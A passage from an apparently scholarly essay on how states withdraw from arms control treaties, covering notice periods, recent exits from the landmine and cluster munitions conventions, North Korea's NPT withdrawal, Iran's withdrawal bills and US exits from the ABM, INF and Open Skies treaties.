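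The Security Council may investigate a withdrawal, declare a threat to the peace, and impose sanctions or authorise force. But this takes nine votes and no veto from a permanent member, and by Bunn and Timerbaev's account China's opposition kept the Council from compelling North Korea to stay in the NPT in 1993. A permanent member that left in bad faith could veto action against itself. The Council would also be judging whether the exit endangers peace rather than whether the reasons were honest, so it could find a threat in a sincere withdrawal followed by a bomb programme and might find none in a dishonest withdrawal by a state with no weapons plans.

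### Naming a supreme interest in advance

A state can reduce argument over its motives for leaving a treaty by announcing beforehand what would make it withdraw. President Clinton did this on 11 August 1995, while governments were still negotiating the comprehensive test ban. He was concerned that American warheads might develop faults that only a test explosion could resolve. The FAS commentary reproduces his statement. The Secretaries of Defense and Energy would take advice from the Nuclear Weapons Council, the directors of the weapons laboratories and the head of US Strategic Command. If the two secretaries then told the president that they could no longer certify a high level of confidence in the safety or reliability of a weapon type critical to the American deterrent, he would be prepared, in consultation with Congress, to withdraw and test. Clinton added that he did not expect any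 president to face that decision.

This safeguard makes it harder to call a withdrawal a pretext, because the criteria predate any quarrel and depend on technical officials as well as the president. Such a withdrawal would also easily meet the requirement that the events relate to the treaty's subject matter. It is less clear that the ageing of a warhead is an "extraordinary" event, since Clinton foresaw it before the treaty existed. The safeguard restrains the United States very little. It names one ground for withdrawal without excluding others, and a president who is "prepared" to leave has not promised to leave if that ground arises or to stay if it does not.

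Other states need not accept such an announcement. Before the two countries signed START, their 1991 treaty cutting long-range nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union declared that an American exit from the ABM Treaty could justify its own exit from START. The United States dismissed this claim as "without legal or military foundation", in a reply quoted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, because only events that had actually jeopardized a party's supreme interests could justify withdrawal. The United States was treating the clause as having limits that another government could point out, which is hard to reconcile with Rusk's position in 1963. The Senate approved START despite the Soviet declaration, with 93 votes in favour.

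## Notice periods and duties that outlast withdrawal

Arms control treaties with an exit clause nearly always set a notice period, the time between a state's announcement that it will withdraw and the day its duties end. Until that day, the state must comply with the whole treaty and may still reverse its decision. Other governments can easily check whether a state has waited long enough, though they can rarely prove that its reasons for leaving are false.

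### What the waiting time is for

A notice period protects the other parties against sudden opportunism, as Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger explain in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (2020). The other parties can use the time to persuade the withdrawing state to stay, to rebuild their own forces in case it leaves, and to negotiate a new agreement, as the United States and Russia did with the Moscow Treaty before the ABM Treaty ended. If the treaty provides for inspections, inspectors keep their access during the notice period. They can count weapons and visit factories a last time, which helps the other parties estimate what the withdrawing state could build later.

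The protection a notice period gives depends on the departing state's breakout time, which is how long it needs to obtain what the treaty forbids once it stops complying. Suppose a treaty requires six months' notice, a state needs ten months to build a banned missile, and its rival needs fourteen months to prepare a defence. If the state complies until its last day as a party, the rival has 6 + 10 = 16 months from the date of notice, which is enough.

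Now suppose the state has already designed the missile, trained crews and bought machine tools, none of which the treaty bans, and so needs only five months to build it. The rival then has eleven months, three fewer than it needs. A nine-month notice period would close the gap. But if the state starts building secretly on the day it gives notice, it will have the missile after five months, while it is still a party, and a longer notice period would not help. The rival is protected only if inspectors discover the work, and some treaties, including the Biological Weapons Convention, have no routine inspections.

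States have cut short the warning that notice periods are meant to give. Peacock and colleagues note that governments do not always meet their obligations before they formally withdraw, and North Korea claimed in 2003 that it owed other NPT members only one more day's notice.

Peacock and colleagues studied 619 environmental agreements and found that states were more likely to sign treaties with relatively long notice periods, although few treaties have them. Security treaties may differ, because a government that fears an attack has more reason to want a quick exit than one that regrets accepting a fishing quota.

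### Notice lengths and other devices

The table gives the minimum notice in each treaty's text.

| Treaty and year of signature | Notice | Other limits on leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | 3 months | |
| NPT, 1968 | 3 months | |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | 3 months | |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | 6 months | |
| CFE Treaty, 1990 | 150 days | |
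| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | 6 months | |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | 90 days | |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | 6 months | |
| Landmine convention, 1997 | 6 months | No exit takes effect while the state is in an armed conflict |
| Moscow Treaty, 2002 | 3 months | |
| Cluster munitions convention, 2008 | 6 months | Same wartime rule |
| New START, 2010 | 3 months | |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | 12 months | Similar wartime rule |
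| *Not security treaties:* | | |
| Energy Charter Treaty, 1994 | 12 months | No notice in the first five years; existing investments protected for 20 years after exit |
| Paris Agreement, 2016 | 12 months | No notice in the first three years |

Almost all the security treaties require less notice than the twelve months that the Vienna Convention sets for treaties with no exit clause. The length of notice also does not closely match how dangerous a withdrawal would be. For example, a state must give twice as much notice to leave the landmine ban as to leave the NPT.

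A state can give notice to leave the Paris Agreement on climate change only after being bound by it for three years, and the exit takes effect a year later. Huikuri and Shim (2024), in *Never Let Me Go*, describe how this affected the United States. President Trump announced on 1 June 2017 that the country would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. His successor rejoined, and the United States was outside the agreement for only 107 days. The wait blunted the exit because it used up nearly all of Trump's first term. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the United States had been back for more than three years, so only the one-year notice period applied.

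Some investment treaties let a state leave only during a fixed window and renew automatically if the state misses it. The International Monetary Fund, by contrast, lets a member leave at any time.

The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors in the energy industry, imposes some surviving duties, which are obligations that still bind a state after it has withdrawn. Lithuania gave notice on 7 August 2025, according to the Energy Charter Secretariat's *Written notification of withdrawal from the Energy Charter Treaty*, and its withdrawal took effect a year later. Until 2046, however, the treaty requires Lithuania to protect investments that existed when the withdrawal took effect.

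An arms control treaty could copy the device, for example by letting inspectors keep visiting the factories they had monitored for some years after a state withdraws. Enforcement would be harder than under an investment treaty, where foreign investors can claim compensation, sometimes billions of dollars, from a state that breaks its promises. No private claimant would have the same interest in a missile factory, so other governments would have to demand compliance from a state that had just decided to leave.

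### Lithuania and the cluster munitions convention

Recent exits from two humanitarian disarmament treaties show how notice works when departing states follow the rules. Lithuania left first, withdrawing from the cluster munitions convention, which bans bombs and shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. It gave notice on 6 September 2024, and its withdrawal took effect six months later, on 6 March 2025.

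In its notice, published in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), the government said it had signed early in the hope that the rest of its region would follow. Instead, Russia, which had not joined, invaded Ukraine and used cluster munitions widely. Lithuania also argued that newer models leave fewer unexploded bomblets behind. It had never made or stockpiled these weapons, so joining had required little of it and leaving did not immediately give it any.

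### Five exits from the landmine convention

On 18 March 2025, twelve days after that exit took effect, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly announced that their countries would leave the landmine convention as well, according to Baltic Sentinel's *Baltic states and Poland withdraw from Ottawa treaty on anti-personnel mines*. Finland decided to leave about two weeks later. The convention requires a departing state to explain its reasons fully but, unlike the treaties with a supreme-interests clause, does not require the state to face any particular degree of danger.

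All five governments cited national or regional security, but their arguments differed. Estonia called its decision "a limited and proportionate response to an acute and ongoing threat" (United Nations, *Estonia*, 2025). Latvia argued that no alternative could replace mines used together with other weapons (United Nations, *Latvia*, 2025). Lithuania argued that membership had not kept mines out of Ukraine, because Russia had never joined and had laid them there (United Nations, *Lithuania*, 2025). Poland complained of a "military asymmetry" that hostile states could exploit (United Nations, *Poland*, 2025). Finland gave its reasons in one paragraph and did not name Russia (United Nations, *Finland*, 2025).

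The plans in the last column are those that Human Rights Watch listed in November 2026.

| State | Notice received | Exit took effect | Plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None listed |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
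| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Appears to be producing or developing them |

The other parties had more warning than the formal six months. The Baltic states left more than nine months after the ministers' announcement, and Poland left eleven months after it. None of the withdrawing governments changed its mind in that time. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025) shows that all five withdrawing states attended the parties' meeting in Geneva in December 2025. Lithuania (2025) defended its "sovereign decision to withdraw" at the meeting. *States Parties Affirm*, by the mine-clearing charity Norwegian People's Aid, reports that numerous parties asked the five to reconsider.

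The remaining members had little need for time to rearm, because the five wanted mines for use against Russia. How far the departing states could prepare while still bound mattered more. Lithuania's defence ministry held back official talks on buying or making mines until the exit took effect, according to The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025). The article also cites a Reuters report from early July 2025, days after Lithuania gave notice, that Lithuania and Finland looked set to start production the following year. The Finnish Foreign Ministry's *Finland’s withdrawal from Ottawa Convention to take effect* presented even planning for the return of mines as something withdrawal would make possible.

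Poland moved faster, with a deputy defence minister announcing in December 2025, two months before its exit, that it would resume producing mines for its eastern border and possibly for export to Ukraine. The military also announced a search for suppliers before the exit took effect, according to UNN's *Poland officially withdraws from the Ottawa Convention*. The day before the exit, Prime Minister Donald Tusk claimed that Poland would be able to mine its eastern border within 48 hours in an emergency, according to a Reuters report relayed by Vestnik Kavkaza. His claim probably rested on mine-laying vehicles already on order, since the government was still talking about restarting production. The convention bans developing, making and acquiring mines but does not clearly ban announcing plans to do these things, so the steps look lawful. They also shortened the time Poland would need to obtain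 mines after leaving.

### What still binds the departed states

Lithuania's notice lists the rules it still accepts, including the Geneva Conventions, which protect civilians and other victims of war, and a 1996 protocol that restricts the use of mines without banning them all. Lithuania promised to fence and mark minefields, warn civilians, record where its mines are and start clearing them once active fighting ends. These duties limit how it may use mines, but it may now make, store and lay them.

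Customary law is unlikely to fill the gap. Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel* counts 35 states that have never joined, including the United States, Russia, China and India, and it is hard to infer a universal ban when several of the largest military powers reject it. The convention's physical effects outlast its legal ones. Latvia destroyed its last stockpiled mines in 2010, so it has to buy or build new ones before it can benefit from leaving.

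### Leaving in wartime

Under Article 20(3) of the landmine convention, a state that is engaged in an armed conflict when its six-month notice period ends stays bound until the conflict ends. If Russia had attacked Estonia in November 2025, Estonia would have been barred from using anti-personnel mines for the whole war, even though it had given notice in peacetime.

The rule is meant to hold states to the ban when they are most tempted to break it. Mines Action Canada quotes Tamar Gabelnick, director of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), accusing the five of "remarkably bad faith" for leaving once a war seemed possible. But because a government cannot leave after an attack, the rule also gives one that fears war a reason to leave early, as the five did. Fear was not the only factor, though, since Norway also borders Russia and has signalled that it will remain a member,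 according to Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention*.

Lebanon accepted the same restriction during a war. It deposited its instrument of accession on 1 May 2026, and the convention took effect for the country on 1 November, according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). Lebanon had been interested in joining since the early 2000s but had cited its security situation as an obstacle.

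### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the convention

The wartime rule left Ukraine with no practical way to withdraw. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy still announced a withdrawal on 29 June 2025, according to Mine Action Review, but the government later chose suspension instead. In parliament, 299 members voted to suspend the convention until Russia's armed aggression had completely stopped, according to Bereziuk's *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention*. The law relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, which covers changed circumstances, and went from introduction to signature within days, according to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025). The notice to the UN, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), is one sentence long and cites no article.

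Ukraine had a serious grievance. *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention*, published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, reports that Ukraine told the depositary in 2016 and 2018 that the convention offered no answer when a state outside it attacked a member, and that nobody responded. After the full-scale invasion in 2022, Russian forces used at least thirteen types of mine. The institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026) says Ukraine's motive was reciprocity, as it did not want to be the only side without mines. However, reciprocity gives Ukraine no right to suspend its duties, because Russia is not a party to the convention and so cannot have committed the material breach that would allow it.

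Article 62 permits suspension, but only on the same conditions as withdrawal, and Ukraine's case fits them badly. The parties had foreseen war, since the convention's ban applies "under any circumstances" and its exit clause expressly covers armed conflict. According to the ICBL, the negotiators in 1997 also considered and rejected a temporary exception for conflicts with states outside the convention. The invasion did not transform Ukraine's duties either, because the ban still required the same conduct. Ukraine also skipped the three-month wait that the Vienna Convention normally requires, dating the suspension from the day before the UN received its notice. It could have pleaded special urgency but did not do so in the notice.

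Human Rights Watch's *States Should Protect Civilians, Defend International Law* (2025) goes further and argues that Article 62 of the Vienna Convention does not apply during armed conflict. The Convention contains no exclusion that broad. Article 73 leaves open how a war between states affects their treaties, so the argument from the landmine convention's own text is safer.

On 31 July Ichikawa (2025), president of the parties' meeting, expressed "deep concern" in *Statement by the 22MSP President* while acknowledging Ukraine's situation. Austria, Belgium, Norway, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the states that formally objected. The Swiss Federal Council argued in *Switzerland submits objection to Ukraine's suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) that the suspension was incompatible with international law, though it had approved 100 million Swiss francs for clearing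 mines in Ukraine.

Before the December meeting, the ICBL warned against saying that the convention merely "did not foresee" suspension, because another government could use that wording as a precedent. The parties, meeting without Ukraine, adopted the firmer words "does not allow". According to Responsible Statecraft, they wanted to deter other states from copying Ukraine rather than condemn it.

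## North Korea's exit from the Non-Proliferation Treaty

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985 as a state without nuclear weapons. It promised not to make any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, check its nuclear material. Inspections began only in 1992, years later than the treaty requires, and within a year they led North Korea to give notice that it would withdraw.

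### Two notices, ten years apart

The first dispute concerned plutonium, a bomb material that forms in reactor fuel and has to be separated from it chemically. North Korea declared a small reactor and a separation plant at Yongbyon, north of its capital, and reported that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium. The inspectors' samples suggested it had separated more. The inspectors asked to examine other sites nearby, but North Korea refused. In February 1993 the IAEA's board backed the inspectors.

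On 12 March 1993 North Korea notified the other parties and the UN Security Council that it would leave the treaty. It cited Team Spirit, an annual American and South Korean military exercise, and a "lack of impartiality" among the inspectors. Bunn and Timerbaev point out that it did not offer to admit inspectors during the three-month notice period, although the treaty still bound it.

On 11 May, the Security Council adopted Resolution 825, which called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and accept inspections but threatened no penalty. China, which opposed compulsion, abstained. North Korea ignored the call but began direct talks with the United States. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it announced that it was suspending it for as long as it considered necessary.

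North Korea then claimed a special status, neither fully inside the treaty nor outside it, and restricted what inspectors could see. In the spring of 1994 it unloaded the Yongbyon reactor without letting inspectors take the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium it had made in earlier years. President Clinton was considering the use of force when former President Jimmy Carter telephoned from North Korea that June to say that its leader, Kim Il Sung, would negotiate. Bunn and Timerbaev place this call in 1993 and link it to North Korea's suspension of its withdrawal notice, but the suspension came a year before the call.

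The talks produced the Agreed Framework of October 1994. North Korea would freeze its Yongbyon plants under IAEA monitoring and later dismantle them. The United States would arrange for two modern power reactors, of a type less suited to making bomb material, and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime. North Korea also agreed to remain a party to the NPT.

The freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years, while the promised reactors fell far behind schedule. In October 2002 American diplomats accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, the other way to make bomb material. They came away believing it had admitted this, but North Korea later denied it. The fuel shipments stopped, and in December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors.

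On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced "an automatic and immediate effectuation of its withdrawal". It argued that it needed to wait only one more day because all but one day of the notice period had passed in 1993. It also said that it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons.

### Did the 2003 exit meet Article X?

Article X requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea claimed that only one day remained on the notice it had suspended in 1993, and this is the weakest part of its case. The NPT does not mention suspending a notice, and the Vienna Convention provides only for revoking one. If North Korea revoked its notice in 1993, it had to give a new three months' notice. If states could suspend a notice instead, any member could do so a day before it took effect and then withdraw on one day's notice decades later. North Korea had also promised in 1994 to remain a party,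 which is hard to reconcile with its claim that the 1993 notice still counted.

This defect may have mattered only briefly. Bunn and Timerbaev concede that far more than three months have passed since the 2003 announcement. If that announcement counts as a new notice, the withdrawal took effect in April 2003 rather than January.

The choice between the two notices also affects which reasons count. In 2003 North Korea complained that President George W. Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States was planning a pre-emptive strike. Bunn and Timerbaev disregard these complaints because North Korea was relying on its 1993 notice, which did not contain them. They reject the 1993 reasons too. They object that the military exercise was routine and non-nuclear, and note that the United States had removed its nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also think the charge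 that inspectors were biased, even if true, would have nothing to do with the treaty's subject.

North Korea's 1993 complaint about inspectors surely related to the subject of the NPT, since inspection is one of the treaty's main mechanisms. The better objection to the 1993 notice is that nothing extraordinary had happened, because the inspectors had only found a discrepancy and asked to investigate it. North Korea's 2003 complaint, that it feared attack by a nuclear power, is a stronger ground. It therefore had to choose between reviving the 1993 notice, which had weak grounds but only one day left to run, and giving a new notice on stronger grounds and waiting three months for it to take effect.

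The duty to notify others poses less of a problem. North Korea notified the Security Council on the day of the announcement, and Bunn and Timerbaev also mention a 2003 letter to the NPT's parties. All of the more than 180 governments knew of the withdrawal, and many discussed it at an NPT meeting that spring, though a strict lawyer could ask whether the letter reached each of them.

### Left, or still a party?

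On one reading, North Korea left lawfully. Article X lets a state leave if it "decides" that its supreme interests are in jeopardy, and North Korea made that decision. Ahlström argues that a state using an exit clause is still keeping its agreement, and he applies this argument to North Korea. On this reading, any fault in the notice ceased to matter after three months. Other governments have also spoken as though North Korea were outside the treaty. In a September 2005 joint statement with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, North Korea promised to return to the NPT at an early date.

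On one reading, North Korea is still a party to the NPT. The argument is that it never gave three full months' notice, since it expressly relied on the notice period that began in 1993, and that it never gave adequate reasons. In April 1993 the treaty's depositaries, the United States, Britain and Russia, publicly questioned whether its reasons were extraordinary events related to the treaty. Under the rule that a withdrawal has no effect unless the state meets the treaty's conditions, North Korea would have remained bound throughout, and each of its nuclear tests would have breached the treaty.

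The case that North Korea had legally left the treaty in January 2003 is poor, but the case that it had left by mid-April is reasonably good. By then the only serious remaining objection was to its reasons for leaving, and the treaty lets the withdrawing state judge those for itself. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, calls the withdrawal article's requirements relatively weak.

The treaty's members have avoided deciding whether North Korea is still a party. When they met in the spring of 2003 to prepare their next review conference, the chairman kept North Korea's nameplate himself and opened no debate on its status. Later meetings used similar arrangements. NPT conferences make such decisions by consensus, and either answer would have caused problems. Declaring that North Korea had left would concede that a state can break the inspection rules, leave and then arm itself lawfully. If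 the conference instead declared that it still belonged, a state that openly builds nuclear weapons would be entitled to a seat and a vote, and the other members would face the question of what they meant to do about it. Governments negotiating with North Korea also did not want to weaken their own position by settling its status.

The usual total of 191 parties to the treaty includes North Korea. The 193 UN members, the Holy See and Palestine make 195 states, and subtracting the four that have never joined (India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan) leaves 191, with North Korea still counted.

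### What followed the exit

The IAEA's board referred North Korea to the Security Council in February 2003. The Council discussed the matter in April but took no action. According to Bunn and Timerbaev, China and Russia insisted on negotiation, and China would probably have vetoed an order to North Korea. Meanwhile, North Korea separated the plutonium in about 8,000 used fuel rods that the IAEA had kept under seal since the 1994 freeze. It announced in February 2005 that it had nuclear weapons and tested one on 9 October 2006.

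Five days after the test, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718. It banned trade with North Korea in major weapons, luxury goods and items useful for nuclear or missile programmes, and ordered states to freeze the assets of those involved in the programmes. It also required North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons and comply strictly with the obligations of NPT parties. The Council's powers do not depend on the NPT, so these duties applied whether or not the withdrawal was legally effective. The wording is also consistent with either view, since the Council demanded both that North Korea "retract its announcement of withdrawal" and that it "return" to the NPT.

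Ahlström, writing before the nuclear test, found that North Korea had suffered no negative consequences for leaving the treaty and feared that this would make it easier for other states to leave. Resolution 1718 only partly addresses this concern. The Security Council deplored the withdrawal in the resolution, but it imposed the sanctions after a nuclear explosion, nearly four years after the withdrawal. A state that left the NPT without testing a weapon could still expect a milder response.

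The sanctions did not stop the programme. North Korea carried out five more tests, the last in September 2017. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored compliance with the sanctions. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and held enough material for up to 40 more.

North Korea would probably have built nuclear weapons in open breach of the NPT if the treaty had contained no exit clause. It had hidden plutonium and refused inspections before its first notice of withdrawal, and it expelled the inspectors before its second. Keeping it formally in the treaty would not have brought them back. North Korea removed the fuel for its first bombs from the reactor in 1994, when it was still a member by any count.

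North Korea's withdrawal weakened other governments' legal case for inspections. While it was undoubtedly a party to the treaty, they could demand inspections as a right, and the IAEA had a board decision to enforce. After January 2003, those governments first had to argue that the treaty still applied. North Korea could also present itself as a state that had never promised to forgo nuclear weapons, or was no longer bound by such a promise.

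The right to withdraw matters more to a state that gets close to a bomb without breaking the rules. The NPT bars its non-nuclear members from "manufacturing" nuclear weapons. Evans and many other lawyers read this as covering only the building of a weapon or, at most, its key components. During the negotiations, the United States rejected a Soviet proposal to also ban preparations for manufacture. On the narrow reading, a member may enrich uranium under inspection for years, learn most of what it needs, and then give three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea is a poor example of this route because it broke the rules. Iran, which has a large enrichment programme, is the more obvious candidate.

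### Iran's withdrawal bills

Iranian officials have threatened to leave the NPT several times, including after the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal in May 2018 and again in January 2020, when European governments were considering whether to refer Iran to the Security Council. Evans's study of whether Iran could lawfully leave dates from this period.

The threats became more serious after Israel and the United States attacked the nuclear sites at Natanz, Isfahan and Fordow in June 2025. During that twelve-day war the Iranian parliament passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, with 221 of the 223 members present in favour, according to the Hezbollah channel Al-Manar. The law made renewed cooperation depend on conditions such as the safety of Iran's nuclear sites and scientists, but it did not take Iran out of the NPT.

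Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. In March, a group of Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to leave the NPT, marked "triple-urgency" to speed it through parliament. According to *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT*, in the state-aligned Tehran Times, the bill would also repeal the 2015 law that put the nuclear deal into effect and endorse new partnerships on peaceful nuclear technology with friendly countries, such as members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and BRICS, two groupings that include China and Russia. One sponsor, Malek Shariati, cited Article X's wording on extraordinary events.

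In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, but they did not reach a final agreement within the sixty days they had set, which ended on 17 August. In September the IAEA's 35-member board voted 23 to 3 to refer Iran to the Security Council for failing to meet its inspection duties, with Russia, China and Niger voting against. The board had last taken this step against Iran two decades earlier.

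Lawmakers responded within weeks. Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT* reports a joint statement urging complete withdrawal "in the shortest possible time". On 20 September the lawmaker Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani announced another triple-urgency bill, which the speaker, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, had to approve before parliament could debate it. *Iranian Lawmakers Submit Bill Seeking NPT Withdrawal*, from Al-Ahed News, another Hezbollah outlet, quotes Haji Deligani as saying that membership "brings us nothing but losses".

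### The case for leaving and the case against

The 130 lawmakers gave four reasons. They said that international bodies had failed to protect Iran's nuclear sites, that attackers had bombed and sabotaged those sites and killed Iranian scientists, and that Iran had not received the help with peaceful nuclear energy that Article IV of the NPT promises. They also said that other governments had used inspections for spying and political pressure, so accepting maximum supervision had only helped enemies identify targets.

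Iran's grounds fit Article X much better than North Korea's did. An attack on nuclear sites under international inspection is an extraordinary event by any ordinary meaning, and it directly concerns the treaty's subject. Evans had already called Iran's grounds arguably more defensible than those in earlier withdrawals, at a time when the main events Iran could cite were sanctions and the American killing of General Qassem Soleimani. Article X, unlike the general rule on changed circumstances, does not stop a state from relying on events to which its own breach contributed. Iran could therefore rely on the attack even if, as a critic could argue, its own failures with inspectors helped bring on the crisis.

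The argument that the NPT failed to protect Iran is weaker. The treaty contains no guarantee against attack, and leaving it would not protect Iran either. If membership restrains an attacker at all, it does so because a government can cite inspectors' findings that its programme is peaceful, and Iran had limited those inspections.

Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, makes the fullest case for Iran staying in the NPT. In an article that the Iranian news site Tabnak summarised in Persian in late 2026, he calls the lawmakers' frustration understandable and the treatment of Iran a double standard. But he argues that leaving the treaty and deciding to build a bomb would expose Iran to military attack before it had a credible deterrent, and would deprive it of legal and diplomatic protection. He wants Iran to remain and the nuclear powers to fulfil their own duty to disarm.

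Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the Iranian parliament's national security committee, likewise opposes leaving the treaty for now. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate, he thinks Iran should leave only once it has a nuclear weapon, because even announcing or debating an exit could harm the country. He also claimed that higher officials had directed that Iran not leave.

Both men describe a danger that the notice period creates for the departing state. The three months' warning is supposed to help the other parties, and two of Iran's adversaries have already shown that they will bomb its nuclear sites. Iran would have to tell the Security Council, where the United States sits, that it planned to leave, and would then remain bound by the treaty for three months while its enemies decided what to do. North Korea faced less risk in 2003 because it could threaten Seoul with artillery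 and claimed it needed to give only one day's notice.

Some Iranian advocates of leaving the NPT do not openly call for a bomb. Ebrahim Rezaei, spokesman of the national security committee, insisted in March that Iran's policy against nuclear weapons was unchanged. Haji Deligani, however, called in September for a nuclear test as soon as possible, according to Tabnak. Leaving the NPT would not show that Iran had decided to build a weapon, but after North Korea's exit few governments would assume that it had not.

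### Iran's position in December 2026

Iran's leaders have treated withdrawal as a bargaining threat. Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, told Al Jazeera in September that Iran had not decided whether to withdraw and that the decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). He affirmed the late Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons, but added that "we do not know what will happen in the future". By 1 November he had suggested that Iran could leave if hostilities resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026).

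Pressure in Iran's parliament to leave the NPT grew during the autumn. A member of the presiding board announced on 4 October that the matter was on the agenda, according to Zee News' *Is Iran getting closer to its first nuke?*. But four weeks later, lawmakers were still asking for at least ten withdrawal bills to be put on the agenda, including one that Haji Deligani said he had drafted more than a year before. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the Supreme Leader, called for a review of defence doctrine and NPT membership. The Iranian newspaper Javan reported late that month that parliament had also registered a double-urgency bill for "automatic" withdrawal, proposed by an organisation of pro-government professors.

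None of the bills had become law by early December. On 23 November, Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs the national security committee, offered to pass one quickly but added that leaving had to be a state-level decision, according to TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*. The lawmakers would therefore provide legal backing for a decision made by others. The Russian daily Kommersant reported the same day that Russia, Iran's most important nuclear partner, does not want it to leave the treaty.

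Global Times' *Iran to take action if US refrains from ending blockade, accepting conditions* (2026) reports that on 1 December the speaker threatened action if the United States did not lift its naval blockade. He spoke of stopping other countries' oil exports from the Gulf, and the report mentions no plan to leave the NPT. Iran remained a party and had not given the three months' notice required for withdrawal.

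## US withdrawals from the ABM, INF and Open Skies treaties

Between 2001 and 2020 the United States gave notice under the exit clauses of three security treaties and left all of them. Nobody doubts that it left, whereas governments still avoid deciding whether North Korea left the NPT. Russia criticised each US decision but never claimed that the United States was still bound. The disagreements are about whether leaving was wise and what it led to.

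| Treaty | Notice given | Exit took effect | Main reason the United States gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM | 13 December 2001 | 13 June 2002 | Missile threats from states and groups outside the treaty |
| INF | 2 February 2019 | 2 August 2019 | Russia's 9M729 missile, which the treaty banned |
| Open Skies | 22 May 2020 | 22 November 2020 | Russian restrictions on observation flights |

### The ABM Treaty

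The ABM Treaty banned nationwide defences against long-range missiles and limited local ones. The 1972 text allowed each side two sites, one around the capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site each, the capital for the Soviet Union and a silo field for the United States. Neither side could develop, test or deploy interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles. The treaty had no inspections, so each side monitored the other with satellites and similar means.

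President George W. Bush wanted a defence that could stop a few missiles fired by a small hostile state at any part of the country, which a single local site could not provide. In its notice of withdrawal, the United States relied entirely on threats from outside the treaty and accused Russia of nothing. In remarks reprinted by the Arms Control Association, Bush described a new and hopeful relationship with Moscow. He argued that a treaty built on the fear of mutual destruction no longer suited two countries that had stopped being enemies.

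The notice also alluded to the attacks of 11 September 2001 as proof that some groups would use weapons of mass destruction against the United States. But Penney (2002), in *Is that Legal?*, a law review comment opposing the exit, notes that the administration had committed itself to missile defence early in its term, before the attacks, and that within a week of them it confirmed its plan to leave. Russian officials pointed out that the hijackers had used simple means that no missile shield could have stopped. Missile technology had spread, but gradually over the three decades since 1972, which is hard to reconcile with the treaty's phrase "extraordinary events".

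The treaty gave nobody the power to rule on that objection, as *Proposed Missile Defenses and the ABM Treaty*, published by the American Society of International Law, had noted in 2001. Penney accepts that six months' notice technically met the treaty's terms, but she doubts that this alone made the exit lawful and would have preferred to modify the treaty.

The two sides had already adapted the treaty through the 1974 protocol and a 1997 agreement on which shorter-range defences it permitted, although the United States never ratified the 1997 agreement. In 2001 Washington instead wanted the two countries to leave together. In his reply, Putin said that the Americans had "persistently proposed" a joint withdrawal and that Russia had refused. Lavrov (2001), then Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, circulated the full reply there in *Letter dated 13 December 2001 from the Permanent Representative*.

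During the notice period the Pentagon prepared to build missile interceptor silos but did not begin construction. On 16 April 2002 Boeing awarded Bechtel a contract of about $60 million for silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, with work to begin in mid-June, according to the Arms Control Association's *Missile Defense Test Site Contracts Awarded*. Officials broke ground on six silos on 15 June, two days after the exit, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Work Starts on 6 Missile Silos in Alaska*. A Pentagon spokesman told the US government broadcaster VOA that construction had to wait for the formal withdrawal. Boese (2002), in *U.S. Withdraws From ABM Treaty; Global Response Muted*, disagrees in part, because the site would have been legal if built strictly for testing. The Pentagon also wanted to be able to use it in an emergency.

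### Russia's reply and the loss of START II

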